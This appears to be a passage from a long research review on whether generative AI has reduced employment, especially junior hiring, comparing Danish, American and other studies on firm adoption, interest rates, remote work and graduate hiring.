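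Employers had underestimated the ratings, and those who saw them raised their own estimates, most of all for clerks and assistants. They also expected higher revenue and profits. Fees for tax advice in Germany are largely fixed, so the extra revenue would have to come from serving more clients. But these employers did not significantly change their plans to hire or dismiss staff. The researchers also linked the answers to a large database of job advertisements and found no change in actual vacancy postings.

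This makes it less likely that firms were keeping clerks only because they didn't know software could do the work. It doesn't show what happens once firms use that software. After seeing the ratings, employers who already used AI regularly reduced both their dismissal plans and their hiring plans. That would shrink a firm gradually if its hiring fell by more than its departures. The postings also cover only a short period. Brüll and colleagues cite a Danish study that found effects on pay and hours of less than 2 percent two years after ChatGPT's release, so a small short-run response is not unusual.

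Research on audit firms comes closer to measuring the effect of AI use on jobs. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Shape Audit Firms?* (2025), a study in the journal Management Science, found that employment rose 4.3 percent on average when audit offices adopted AI. It compared changes in headcount across local offices, so permanent differences in office size would not affect the result. But an office that is winning clients has reason to both hire and invest in new tools, so growth may have led to AI adoption rather than the reverse. An early version won an award in 2021, so the evidence mainly concerns the AI that auditors had before ChatGPT, such as tools for detecting anomalies and fraud.

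Accounting departments inside other companies may be changing differently. Companies are hiring fewer people for traditional accounting work and more people to automate it, according to a research summary from UNC Kenan-Flagler (2026). Their investment in AI for accounting has accelerated since 2018, so this trend also began before generative AI. One of the researchers, Gallemore, suggests that a company that used to need 10 or 20 junior accountants might now need only two to oversee the process, but that is an illustration rather than an estimate.

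Both findings could be correct. An audit firm sells its accountants' work, so it can win more clients if they work faster. A manufacturer's finance department has only one set of books to close each month, so if its accountants finish sooner, the company has less reason to replace the next one who leaves.

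## Whether firms that adopt AI employ fewer people

Most research on AI and jobs compares occupations by their exposure to AI, but an accountant gets the same exposure score whether her firm does half its bookkeeping with AI or forbids it. If AI is eliminating jobs, most of the losses should occur at firms that use it, so comparing adopters with non-adopters is a more direct test. The comparison also controls for anything that affects a whole occupation equally, such as a shortage of accounting graduates.

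Two large studies have compared firms that adopted AI with those that didn't, across many occupations. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) found no sign that adopters in Denmark employed fewer people. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that adopters in the United States employed fewer junior staff.

### Firms choose whether to adopt

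Firms that adopt AI often differ from other firms before they adopt it. Hosseini and Lichtinger cite research finding that US firms that invested in AI in the 2010s grew faster in sales and employment. Suppose two agencies each have 100 employees. One is winning clients and would have grown to 120 without AI, but it adopts AI and grows only to 110. The other doesn't use AI and stays at 100. Comparing the two makes it look as if AI added 10 jobs, when it actually prevented 10. Researchers can check whether adopters were growing faster before they adopted AI, but this won't reveal the problem if the faster growth and the adoption began together.

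Comparing adopters with other firms can also hide job losses. An agency that uses AI to cut its prices may take clients from a rival, keeping all 100 of its employees while the rival shrinks from 100 to 90. Adoption then appears to protect jobs, although the two agencies together have lost 10. If both agencies stop hiring because they expect AI to do the work soon, the comparison shows no difference between them.

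It is also hard to tell who uses AI. In the Danish survey, about 41 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work even where their employer didn't encourage it, provide one or offer training. A study that relied on company policy would count those workplaces as non-adopters. Including AI users in the comparison group makes the two groups look more alike, which tends to hide any effect on employment, whether positive or negative.

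### Danish workplaces that encourage chatbots

In late 2023 and late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers with the help of Statistics Denmark. Most of the results come from the second survey, which got usable answers from about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers linked the answers to monthly administrative records of pay, hours and occupation through December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

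The study covers 11 occupations that are highly exposed to chatbots: accountants, journalists, marketing professionals, teachers, software developers, office clerks, financial advisors, legal professionals, and specialists in customer support, IT support and human resources. The list includes no designers and has no separate category for bookkeepers. The occupations closest to writers are journalists and marketing professionals.

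By late 2024, 43 percent of these workers said their employer encouraged chatbot use, another 21 percent said their employer allowed it, and 6 percent said their employer prohibited it. Where employers encouraged use and provided both training and a company chatbot, 93 percent of workers had used a chatbot for work and 28 percent did so daily.

Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users in the same occupation, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged use and 4 percent if it didn't, but they had also earned more before ChatGPT existed. Once the researchers accounted for that, they found no effect on earnings, hours or hourly wages. They also found none for daily users or for people who reported saving more than an hour on days when they used a chatbot. The 95 percent confidence intervals rule out average effects larger than 2 percent. (Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues quote a limit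 of 1 percent in their review, which comes from the 2025 version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*.)

Everyone in this sample was working in one of the 11 occupations in June 2024, so comparing these workers can't show whether people lost their jobs to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore also compared workplaces. They found no difference in how employment in these occupations changed between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't, and their estimates again rule out effects larger than 2 percent. Hiring and departures didn't differ either. They also followed people who had worked at either kind of workplace before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left, and found no difference in hours between the two groups.

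The results for single occupations are much less precise. For the three most relevant occupations, the table shows how many people answered the 2024 survey and how much time chatbot users said they saved.

| | Accountants | Journalists | Marketing professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 2,793 | 325 | 1,781 |
| Users who reported saving time | 71% | 67% | 90% |
| Average time saved, as a share of users' work hours | 1.6% | 2.5% | 6.1% |
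| Users who reported better work | 52% | 39% | 70% |

Humlum and Vestergaard report no statistically significant effect on pay or employment in any occupation, with most estimates near zero. Their charts of results by occupation omit journalists, perhaps because so few took part, so there is little evidence about them. Marketing is a more demanding test of the finding because its workers reported the largest time savings of any group, and Danish employers could have adjusted their pay, which is mostly set individually.

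Much of the saved time seems to have gone into other work. Across all occupations, 85 percent of users who saved time spent some of it on different tasks. Some of these tasks were new, such as prompting a chatbot for product descriptions or checking what it had written. Employers have less reason to cut marketing staff who use the saved time for other work.

### Young workers in Denmark

Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen in many of the exposed Danish occupations, as it has in ADP's American records. Humlum and Vestergaard include journalists and marketing professionals among the affected occupations but don't mention accountants. Across the 11 occupations, this age group held about 8 percent of the jobs in October 2022, and its share had fallen by about 0.6 percentage points by December 2024.

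The fall was no larger at workplaces that encouraged chatbots. The estimates rule out an extra decline of more than a third of a percentage point there. Since about 43 percent of workplaces encouraged use, the most that encouragement could have taken off the overall share is

0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 percentage points,

which is less than a quarter of the decline. Most of it must have come from something that affected both kinds of workplace. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest the state of the economy, or hiring freezes by firms that expected AI to change their needs. A freeze of that kind would still be an effect of AI, though the comparison couldn't detect it.

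The two groups of workplaces were otherwise fairly similar. Firms that encouraged chatbots tended to be slightly younger and more productive, but observable firm characteristics explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within an occupation. This makes it less likely that growth at fast-growing firms masked job losses.

A weakness is that the survey recorded employers' policies in late 2024, although many employers had restricted ChatGPT at first. A workplace that began encouraging chatbots in summer 2024 therefore counts as encouraging for the whole two years. The contrast between the groups is also limited because a substantial share of workers had used a chatbot even without encouragement, and encouragement raised that share by 36 percentage points.

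The sample may miss some of the firms that cut the most jobs. The researchers selected workplaces that still employed someone in a given occupation in mid-2024, so a company that had already dismissed its only marketing writer could not be among them. Office clerks and teachers made up nearly half of the respondents, so the combined results depend heavily on these two groups, and schools need a teacher in each classroom even if lessons take less time to prepare.

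### American firms that recruit AI specialists

Hosseini and Lichtinger inferred AI use from job postings because they had no survey of it. They searched almost 200 million US postings for words related to generative AI, then used a language model to judge whether each match was for a "GenAI integrator", someone whose job is to build the technology into the firm's work or to operate it. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had at least one such posting. By March 2025 there were 10,433 adopters, 3.7 percent of the firms in the sample. Most adopters were large, and as a group they accounted for about 16 percent of all positions.

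The employment data come from LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers, which the data company Revelio Labs sorted into seven levels of seniority. The researchers treated the lowest two as junior and the rest as senior.

Junior employment at adopters and non-adopters followed the same trend from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters relative to non-adopters in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9 percent lower after six quarters, though the number of junior employees at adopters did not necessarily fall. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters since 2015 and continued to do so.

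A firm that adopted AI while losing business would normally cut back at every level, so Hosseini and Lichtinger compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm. They again found a relative decline in junior employment of roughly 9 percent. They also allowed for industry trends that affect junior and senior staff differently. A shock that hit junior jobs at these particular firms could still explain the result. For example, companies that hired too many graduates in 2021 may also have been the quickest to take an interest in AI.

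The loss of junior jobs came mainly from slower hiring. Junior staff left adopters less often than before, relative to other firms, but hiring fell by considerably more. Promotions rose slightly, which explains little of the decline. Adopters also posted fewer junior jobs, so they seem to have wanted fewer juniors rather than failed to find them.

At firms that adopted AI, junior employment fell about 7 percent more in the occupations highly exposed to AI than in the least exposed ones, which makes AI a more plausible cause of the decline. After 2023, tasks that AI can do also became less common in these firms' postings for junior jobs, but not in their postings for senior jobs.

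The decline began only weeks after ChatGPT's release, when few firms can have automated much. The adopter group includes every firm that advertised for an AI specialist by March 2025, so some of its firms hadn't yet done so when the decline began. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms cut hiring for jobs they expected AI to take over. If those firms expected too much of AI, junior hiring could recover.

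They also aligned firms by the date of their first job posting for an AI specialist. Junior employment at adopters showed no unusual trend in the two years before that date. It began to fall about two quarters afterward and was 8 percent lower after two years. This is better evidence that adoption itself matters than the main comparison is, although a firm may start using AI well before it advertises for a specialist.

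Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report that US firms adopting AI cut hiring of 22- to 25-year-olds by 13 percent, but that number seems to come from the first version of the ADP study, which didn't identify adopters.

### Why the Danish and American results differ

The two studies define adoption very differently. In the Danish study, a workplace counts as an adopter if a worker there says her employer encourages chatbot use, while in the American study, a firm must have advertised for someone to build AI into its operations. Most firms that only encourage their staff to use ChatGPT would therefore be in the American comparison group. Such encouragement may not affect hiring, but a company that pays a specialist to automate its work is more likely to be planning to employ fewer people.

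The Danish results are precise enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. If 22- to 25-year-olds held 8 percent of the jobs, and encouragement lowered that share by at most a third of a point, then it reduced young employment relative to the total by at most

0.33 / 8 ≈ 4 percent.

That is less than half the American estimate. Timing doesn't explain the difference either, because the 9 percent US decline had appeared by mid-2024, well within the period the Danish data cover.

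The studies also count different people. Someone who changes careers at 35 and takes a junior position belongs to the affected group in the American data but not in the Danish data. The Danish data come from tax records, while the American data come from LinkedIn, where people report their own jobs. If a graduate waits a year to list her first job, her employer appears to have hired one fewer person. Such delays would distort the comparison between adopters and other firms only if new staff at adopters were slower to update their profiles. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the profiles again in April 2026 to catch late entries.

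National differences probably don't explain much, because the relative employment of young people in exposed occupations has fallen in the Nordic countries too. In a Swedish study that Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in highly exposed occupations fell about 5.5 percent relative to less exposed occupations at the same employers. The Danish finding is about where such losses occurred and is consistent with them.

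Both studies could be right if only the firms that set out to automate work are hiring fewer juniors. In that case, adoption would explain only a small part of the decline in young people's employment. Adopters have 16 percent of the positions in the American sample. If they also have 16 percent of the junior ones, a 9 percent loss there amounts to

0.16 × 0.09 ≈ 1.4 percent

of all junior jobs, far less than the 19 percent gap in ADP's records. The calculation leaves out firms that use AI without recruiting a specialist, and firms that stopped hiring because they expected to use it later. The direction may not be the same everywhere, either. Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, mention a 2026 study by Baird and colleagues that found a positive association with entry-level hiring.

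### How employers rewrote their job postings

A firm can also respond to AI by keeping a job and changing what it involves. In *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) studied this using 9.4 million US job postings from January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each posting and judge whether generative AI could substantially speed them up. This gives each posting its own exposure score, whereas most studies give every copywriting job the same score.

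Average exposure can fall because employers advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they still advertise. Suppose an agency advertises 50 copywriting jobs, with 60 percent of their tasks exposed, and 50 event-planning jobs, with 20 percent exposed. The average is 40 percent. A year later it advertises 40 copywriting jobs, now with 50 percent of their tasks exposed, and 60 event-planning jobs that haven't changed. The average is now 32 percent. The change in the mix of jobs alone would have lowered the average by 4 points, and the change in copywriting tasks alone by 5. Together they lowered it by 8 points instead of 9 because the change in tasks applied to fewer copywriting jobs.

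In the real postings, Wang and colleagues attribute 52 percent of the decline in exposure from the third quarter of 2023 onward to changes in the mix of jobs, 39.5 percent to changes within jobs, and the rest to the combination of the two. Among senior postings, the mix accounted for 71 percent of the decline. Employers changed both the mix and the content of junior postings, so beginners may find fewer openings in their field and different duties in those that remain.

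These percentages break down a change in average exposure and don't measure how many jobs employers cut. The study also measures what AI could do and doesn't record which employers use it. Average exposure peaked in early 2022, before ChatGPT, and partly recovered after 2023, so AI is unlikely to be the only cause of the decline. Employers may also have started writing job ads with chatbots, which could change the tasks listed without changing the job.

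### What employers report and what they expect

For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues asked employers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia whether AI had changed how many people they employ. Humlum and Vestergaard report that the survey found widespread use of generative AI but limited perceived effects on employment. This fits the Danish results, though executives may not know how many people they would have hired without AI.

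*Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) uses a US Census Bureau survey of businesses. Humlum and Vestergaard cite it among surveys of mostly older kinds of AI that found relatively low use. Low use at that stage would have limited any effect on total employment, but it is weak evidence of what has happened since. A business may also answer that it doesn't use AI when its employees do.

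Employers' predictions are much more dramatic. In an April 2024 survey of 804 US hiring managers, which Hosseini and Lichtinger cite, 78 percent expected to lay off recent graduates because of AI. Yet in Hosseini and Lichtinger's own data, junior staff at firms that adopted AI became less likely to leave, relative to junior staff at other firms. The hiring managers and the adopting firms aren't the same group, but the contrast is a good reason to keep expected cuts separate from cuts already made.

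The same caution applies to the World Economic Forum's ranking of declining jobs, which shows the jobs employers expect to need less. A place on the list isn't evidence that an occupation has already lost work to AI. These expectations may still affect employment now if they lead firms to stop hiring.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

Hosseini and Lichtinger report that prominent US companies changed their hiring in early 2023 and gave AI as the reason. Wang and colleagues note that executives at Anthropic, Amazon and Ford have since connected AI with possible reductions in white-collar jobs, but that such accounts aren't systematic evidence. Researchers also used California unemployment claims to trace layoffs at six large employers, but the claims can't show whether AI took over the work.

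A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, to avoid telling investors that it hired too many people in 2021 or is losing customers. A company may also cut staff to pay for its spending on AI, in which case AI contributed to the layoffs without doing anyone's job. And companies that sell AI, such as Anthropic, have a commercial interest in people believing that it can replace workers.

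Other companies, particularly in the media, have reason to keep quiet about AI. Some may not recognize AI's role in their layoffs. If an advertising agency loses a client that now writes its own copy with a chatbot, the agency will probably attribute the resulting layoffs to lost business.

Announcements also miss jobs that disappear when a firm stops hiring beginners or doesn't replace people who leave. Hosseini and Lichtinger quote a July 2025 Wall Street Journal article in which a recruiter at the firm Hirewell said marketing agencies had almost stopped asking for entry-level staff. That is one recruiter's impression, but it matches their own finding that adopters lost junior jobs mainly through slower hiring. Many of Ramp's customers stopped buying from freelancers, which a company wouldn't announce either.

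## Whether interest rates, remote work or older trends explain the timing

AI was one of several things changing when employment began to weaken for young people in jobs exposed to it. Employers had hired heavily in 2021, as the economy recovered from the pandemic. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and hiring slowed for the rest of the year, starting months before ChatGPT came out in November.

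ChatGPT was also much weaker then than today's models. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) cite an estimate that the length of tasks AI models can finish with a 50 percent success rate has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and about every three months from 2024 on. If firms were replacing people with AI, one would expect small job losses in 2023 and much larger ones by 2026. Employers who stopped hiring because of what they expected AI to do could have acted sooner, though.

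The uncertainty about timing mainly concerns employees. A freelance client can replace a writer with ChatGPT in an afternoon. Teutloff and colleagues tested for a drop in demand for freelance writing and translation in May 2022, two months after interest rates began to rise, and found none.

### Losses that began before ChatGPT

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, by Frank and colleagues, uses unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025, the LinkedIn profiles of about 10.6 million people, and 3 million university course syllabi.

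They used the claims to estimate unemployment risk, which is roughly the chance that a worker in a given occupation is claiming benefits in a given month. The risk is usually 20 to 80 percent lower in highly exposed occupations, such as computing, than in the least exposed, such as construction. That gap grew during the pandemic, when office staff could work from home. It began to shrink sharply in early 2022, and in some quarters since 2023 it has disappeared. Among the most exposed occupations, risk rose from a low point in early 2022 and then leveled off after ChatGPT's release. Some of the rise was a return to normal, since the risk is now close to its pre-pandemic level.

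The claims records divide workers into only 22 broad groups. Office and administrative workers (including bookkeepers) and business and financial workers (including accountants) both had large increases that started before ChatGPT and later flattened or reversed. Writers and designers share a group with actors and athletes, so these records can't show when their losses occurred.

New graduates rarely qualify for benefits, so Frank and colleagues used LinkedIn to see which jobs they got. If the class of 2021 took 4 percent of all the first jobs that graduates started in one month, but 5 percent of those in the tenth most exposed to AI, it would have a 25 percent surplus in exposed jobs. The classes of 2013 to 2020 each had a surplus in their first few months after graduation, and it faded at nearly the same pace each time. The classes of 2021 and 2022 did significantly worse, but both had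 fallen behind before ChatGPT's release, and there was no sharp change when it came out. These classes also got fewer of the best-paid jobs, so their difficulties weren't limited to work that AI can do.

Job postings show a similar pattern. *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (New York Fed, Liberty Street Economics, 2026) found that postings for occupations exposed to AI began falling behind those for other occupations before 2022, and that the gap stopped growing after 2023. Within exposed occupations, postings for junior and senior jobs moved roughly in parallel.

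*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) uses OEWS data back to 2012 and reports that the link between AI exposure and weaker employment in office and professional work is much older than generative AI. Generative AI could still have contributed later, since the link was stronger from 2022 to 2025 than from 2019 to 2022. But the earlier period includes the pandemic, so the comparison can't establish that AI strengthened the link.

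One LinkedIn result also fits AI as a cause. Exposed first jobs used to pay more than other first jobs, and this premium was about 70 percent smaller among jobs that began after ChatGPT's release. But after the release, graduates whose courses had covered more of the skills AI can now supply found work slightly faster than other graduates. That is hard to explain if employers no longer valued those skills, though the effect is tiny and the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier.

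### The case for interest rates

*Looking for the Ladder*, by Google economists Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), challenges the Stanford study most directly. It argues that young workers' losses mostly reflect the fastest rise in interest rates in four decades.

Iscenko and Curto Millet used 238 million US job postings and the same AI exposure scores as the Stanford researchers. Postings for the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, as interest rates began to rise, and fell sharply for the rest of that year. About 38 percent of workers in these occupations are in information, finance, or professional and technical services, compared with less than 2 percent of workers in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs and economic uncertainty.

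They also doubt that firms could have replaced people so quickly. In software development and customer service, the Stanford paper's two main examples, almost half of young workers' losses had occurred by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy and security guarantees for companies, didn't come out until that August.

A hiring freeze that applies to every age can look as if it targets young workers. Suppose an occupation employs 100 people of each age from 22 to 65, and nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. The 22-to-25 group shrinks by a quarter, from 400 to 300, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. The 26-to-30 group stays at 500, because the 100 people who turn 26 replace the 100 who turn 31.

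By the same arithmetic, an employment gap can keep growing after hiring has stabilized. If the occupation hires 90 new 22-year-olds a year instead of 100, the youngest group falls to 390 after one year and 360 after four. A single drop in hiring in 2022 could keep reducing young employment until 2026, which would help explain why the gap is stable in postings but growing in payroll data. But this explanation requires hiring in exposed jobs to stay low long after rates stopped rising.

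In February 2026, the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen responded in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, using published estimates of how sensitive employment in each occupation is to interest rates. On average, occupations more exposed to AI were less sensitive to rates. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. When they split occupations into a more rate-sensitive half and a less rate-sensitive half, young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI did worse than average in both.

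These estimates may not fit the jobs in question. They come from rate changes before 2020, mostly reflect effects on industries that produce goods, and don't separate younger from older workers. If higher rates cut off funding for start-ups, which then dropped their marketing agencies, the estimates could easily miss the effect.

When the researchers compared occupations within the same firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, and they conceded that earlier losses were at least partly due to other causes. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that began in 2024, since firms had by then had a year to adopt it. However, these within-firm estimates became less stable in the August revision of the researchers' main paper.

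Frank and colleagues found more support for interest rates. In their data, unemployment risk in AI-exposed occupations seems to have risen after ChatGPT's release, but the effect disappears once their model allows those occupations to respond differently to the Fed's interest rate. However, rates were higher throughout the period after the release than at any earlier time in the data, so the test cannot easily separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates.

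Other changes in 2022 could have had similar effects. Frank and colleagues mention a US tax rule that made companies spread their deductions for software development over five years, which raised the cost of employing programmers. The rule can't explain much of the gap in payroll data, because the gap hardly changes when computer occupations are excluded.

### What happens to the gap with controls

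In their August 2026 revision, Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table shows how far employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, from November 2022 to June 2026. (The 19 percent gap in their headline compares larger groups of occupations.)

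| Characteristics taken into account | Gap, in percentage points | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | ±7.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | ±8.0 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | ±9.0 |
| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | ±10.4 |
| All three | 8.0 | ±11.2 |

Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the estimate, adjusting for remote work changes it slightly, and adjusting for education halves it. With all three adjustments, the gap is no longer statistically significant, but the margin of error includes both zero and the original 17.9 points. The margin is so wide partly because few comparable occupations exist. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent college graduates among its workers.

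Education could explain the gap instead. The pandemic disrupted schools and universities, so recent graduates may have been less prepared than earlier ones. Employers might also have needed fewer graduates for reasons unrelated to AI. Occupations exposed to AI employ more graduates, so either change would look like an effect of AI.

But AI could be reducing hiring most in jobs that require a degree, because language models are good at reproducing what students learn from textbooks. Suppose AI has reduced entry-level hiring by a fifth in every such job and has had no effect elsewhere. Controlling for education, which means comparing jobs with the same share of graduates, would then remove the effect researchers want to measure, because hiring would have fallen equally in all the graduate jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this control as a range.

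Among occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, employment of young workers fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in the least exposed, which a slump in graduate hiring can't easily explain. Where more than 70 percent have degrees, employment of young workers fell overall, and exposure made much less difference. Most accountants, writers and graphic designers have degrees, so for them it is especially hard to tell AI's effect from a general slump in graduate hiring.

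Young workers in the most exposed jobs did unusually well during the pandemic. By mid-2020, their employment had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed jobs. They had lost that advantage by November 2022 and have since fallen 17 or 18 points behind.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that if the end of a pandemic boom had caused the decline, it should have stopped once employment returned to its old relative level. That is a good argument against the boom as the whole explanation. But the decline didn't speed up after ChatGPT's release. It was 13 points from mid-2020 to November 2022 and 17 or 18 points from then to June 2026, or about 5 points a year in both periods. If AI replaced the pandemic as the main cause, the decline continued at almost the same speed despite the change in cause.

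### A break in hiring at ChatGPT's release

Census Bureau records provide the clearest sign of a change in late 2022. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker compared hiring of 22- to 24-year-olds across industries in each state. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, hiring dropped immediately after ChatGPT's release and stayed lower. Young workers' employment in those industries fell 12 percent over the next ten quarters, while it remained stable in less exposed industries.

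The hiring rate had largely recovered by early 2025, but only because there were fewer young employees. If a firm with 100 young employees hires 40 a year, its hiring rate is 40 percent. If it later has 90 and hires 36, the rate is still 40 percent, although four fewer people get jobs.

Tucker also found that highly exposed industries were not particularly sensitive to unexpected changes in monetary policy. He estimates that such changes through 2023 could explain up to a quarter of the relative fall in young workers' employment by mid-2025, or about 3 points if the whole 12 percent counts as the relative decline. That estimate leaves out any harm from rate increases that investors had already expected. He found no evidence that the unexpected changes explain the sudden drop in hiring.

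The timing supports the AI explanation less than it first appears to, because a drop this quick, like the early decline at American firms that adopted AI, suggests that firms were acting on what they expected of AI or that something else happened in the same quarter. Tucker also found signs of earlier shifts in young people's employment and hiring around the start of the pandemic. But when ChatGPT was released, hiring to replace departing young workers fell abruptly compared with hiring to replace older workers in the same industries, which a gradual trend can't explain.

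### Remote work

A firm may be less willing to hire beginners if their supervisors work from home. Beginners learn partly by watching colleagues and asking questions, and a manager can't easily see when a remote trainee is stuck. Lambert and Schindler's *The Broken Ladder* (2026) attributes the fall in junior hiring more to these difficulties than to AI exposure.

The data include 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. The jobs that people can do remotely are largely the jobs that AI can help with. The correlation between occupations' rankings on remote work and AI exposure is 0.77, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Accountants and technical writers rank near the top of both.

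Lambert and Schindler compared groups of jobs within firms, first considering exposure to remote work and AI separately. They found that the share of new hires going to juniors fell by 1.9 percentage points for each standard deviation of exposure to remote work, and by 1.6 points for each standard deviation of exposure to AI. When they included both, the estimate for remote work shrank only to 1.6 points, while the estimate for AI shrank to 0.45 and was no longer statistically significant.

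They then looked at firms that had advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022. These firms later reduced the junior share of hires and the share of postings open to people with little experience by about 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points more than firms whose jobs were similarly suited to remote work and similarly exposed to AI. Measuring adoption gives better evidence than measuring exposure alone, but they had no equivalent measure of which firms used AI. According to research cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, firms that adopted remote work were more likely to adopt generative AI later, so some of the apparent effect of remote work may be due to AI.

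The timing only partly supports remote work as the cause. Offices emptied in 2020, but much of the fall in junior hiring came later. Lambert and Schindler suggest that firms changed their hiring once emergency remote-work arrangements became permanent. *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, a commentary on their study, notes that the junior share of hires was already about 5 points below its 2019 level when ChatGPT came out. It eventually fell to 8 to 11 points below that level, so roughly half of the drop came before ChatGPT's release.

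The Stanford researchers tried to reproduce this result in ADP's records, using a method as close as possible to Lambert and Schindler's, but AI exposure still predicted a fall in young people's share of new hires after they accounted for remote work. Lambert and Schindler identified beginners in online résumés, mainly by job title and work history, while the Stanford researchers used payroll records and age. Either difference could explain the disagreement. Young workers in exposed jobs also fell behind in occupations that are hard to do from home, which remote work can't explain.

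### A general shortage of openings

Young people are vulnerable to any slowdown in hiring. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) relates their employment to five changes in the labor market, including total job openings and postings that ask for AI skills. Between April 2023 and December 2025, the share of 18- to 24-year-olds with a job fell 2.2 percentage points, while the share of people aged 25 to 64 with a job rose slightly. The drop in job openings explained the largest part of the decline among young people.

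Demand for AI skills accounted for about 45 percent of the fall in young people's employment and a third of the rise in their unemployment. Contributions like these can add up to more than 100 percent because some other factors worked in the opposite direction. They are also a poor measure of how far AI has replaced workers. A posting for a machine-learning engineer counts as AI demand, but an agency that stops advertising for junior copywriters because it uses a chatbot only lowers the total number of openings. In the model, those lost jobs would count as weak general demand. The study also starts in April 2023, too late to show whether the job market for young people began to weaken before ChatGPT's release.

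Past recessions also help in judging what an ordinary slump can do. In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) applied today's exposure scores to industries in 2001 and 2008–09, when generative AI could not have been the cause. The table gives the change in employment from just before each downturn to about three years later, and from 2021–22 to the end of 2025. It covers the 21 states with data for all three periods, and the changes are converted from logarithms to percentages.

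| | 2001 recession and aftermath | 2008–09 recession and aftermath | Recent period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 22–24, most exposed industries | −10% | −23% | −13% |
| Ages 22–24, other industries | +6% | −9% | +9% |
| Ages 35–44, most exposed industries | −7% | −7% | +2% |
| Ages 35–44, other industries | −6% | −10% | +7% |
| Extra loss for the young in exposed industries | −15% | −18% | −16% |

The last row shows how much further young workers fell behind in exposed industries than older workers did. The three figures are close, so a loss concentrated among young people in exposed jobs can happen without AI. But there has been no recession since 2022, and in earlier periods without one, the same measure mostly stayed between an 8 percent loss and a 9 percent gain. Young workers' relative losses have therefore been as large as in a recession, even though employment around them grew.

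Even so, Meng and Chen could not firmly tie the recent loss to AI exposure. When they randomly swapped exposure scores among industries in the same broad sector, they got a result at least as large about 12 percent of the time. The loss may therefore have more to do with the sectors young people work in than with the tasks AI can do. They also could not rule out interest rates as the cause, because their measure of sensitivity to rates was too weak.

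### More recent losses

If AI is replacing beginners, their losses should have grown as models improved. Meng and Chen found some evidence of this in the Current Population Survey. Between November 2022 and June 2025, young workers in exposed occupations fell only about 2 percent behind, which could easily be chance. From July 2025 to September 2026, the gap was 12 percent. Interest rates had been falling by then, and most firms had settled their policies on remote work, so this timing favors AI as the explanation.

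The survey was too small to reliably detect a gap of less than about 11 percent in the earlier period, so the losses may have started earlier than they seem to. When Meng and Chen weighted each combination of occupation and state equally, instead of adding up national employment, the later gap shrank to 2 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

Dominski and Lee also found the largest losses in the most recent data. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since updated to mid-2026, measures how much each occupation's exposure rose as AI improved. Occupations with larger increases did not lose employment overall, but they lost young workers, mostly people without a college degree. A slump in graduate hiring is therefore less likely to be the only cause. Most of the decline was in office and administrative jobs, particularly customer service. Bookkeepers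 belong to the same broad group, but their employment may not have fallen.

In ADP's records, young workers' losses are associated with using AI to automate work, but not with using it to complement work. Neither interest rates nor remote work can easily explain that difference. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in the household survey, but the estimate was imprecise and depended on how they treated earlier trends.

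The explanations can also overlap. A firm short of money because of higher rates may stop hiring, then find that AI lets it manage without the junior staff it would have hired. The table shows the pattern to expect from each explanation alone, followed by the pattern in ADP's records.

| Explanation | Timing | Age | Automating and complementary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does beginners' work | Small losses from 2023, growing as AI improves | Mostly beginners | Losses with automating use; little change or gains with complementary use |
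| Employers expect AI to do the work | Possible within weeks of ChatGPT's release; reversed if AI disappoints | Mostly beginners, because firms cut hiring first | Losses where employers expect automation, even if current use is low |
| Higher interest rates | From spring 2022, easing some time after rates fall | Mostly the young, through slower hiring | No clear difference |
| End of the pandemic hiring boom | From 2022, stopping near the old level | Mostly the young, through slower hiring | No clear difference |
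| Remote work | Gradual, as arrangements became permanent | Beginners who need supervision | No clear difference |
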